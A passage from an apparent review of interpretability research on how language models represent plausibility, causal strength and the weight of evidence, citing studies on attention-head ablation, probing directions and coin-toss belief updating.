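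Nearly all of this work studies answers that models give immediately. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), researchers switched off three attention heads in Gemma 4 26B, and the accuracy of its immediate answers in a visual matching task fell to chance. When the model could write out its reasoning first, it scored 100% even without those heads. The task wasn't causal, but the result shows that a model can reach the same answer by a different route when it reasons in writing. Findings about immediate answers may therefore not apply to current reasoning models, whose written steps can also matter.

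### How graded readings relate to labels

*Causal Tongue-Tie* converts a probe's numerical output into a choice between two directions, which discards how close the number was to the threshold. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) made more use of the numbers in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, which studied sentences about probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or yesterday, respectively. For each pair of categories, they subtracted the hidden states of matching sentences and averaged the differences to get a direction from one category to the other.

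In models with at least two billion parameters, a sentence's position along these directions predicted its category at least as well as the probability the model assigned to it, and sometimes much better. The positions also contained information that a label leaves out. Sentences between two categories tended to be ones that people disagreed about, and some directions matched people's ratings of how likely an event was. Smaller models did considerably worse, which makes it seem even more likely that the near-perfect probe on the half-billion-parameter Qwen model detected something simple.

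How plausible an event is differs from how strongly it causes an effect. Snow chills a drink about as well as ice does, but people rarely use it, so a sentence about chilling a drink with snow counts as improbable. Researchers who wanted to read causal strength from a hidden state would have to choose which alternatives to compare the cause with, just as they do when they compute causal strength from text.

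Networks can also use evidence of varying strength about causes, at least when they are trained only on that task. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) studied small networks that judged from a series of observations whether a hidden common cause was present. When researchers swapped parts of the internal state between two runs with different evidence, one attention layer and the connection that bypasses it accounted for the whole difference in the networks' predictions.

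Even if a model's estimate is accurate, we may not be able to predict from it how the model will respond to new evidence. Someone who starts with no preference should put the chance of heads at 50% after seeing either one head in two coin tosses or 20 heads in 40. After one more head, the estimate should rise to 60% in the first case but only to 51% in the second. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a belief's content as the estimate and its weight as the amount of evidence it is worth. They tested nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters by giving them evidence about a coin and then adding new tosses.

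A list of 64 tosses and a summary of the same tosses should affect a model's estimate equally. Depending on the model, the list counted as 20 to 53 tosses and the summary as 9 to 151, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models reasoned first, adding the counts to the prompt, both forms counted as 58 to 67 tosses. Directly changing a model's hidden states also made it give the estimate it would give after seeing a list. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses erased this change, but an irrelevant passage of the same length did not.

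Causal judgements may have the same problem. Two models could give the same strength for the link between a peel and a fall, whether researchers ask for it or read it from the hidden states. The models could still differ in how far they lower that strength after being told that the peel was dry. To find this difference, researchers would have to add that fact and measure the change.
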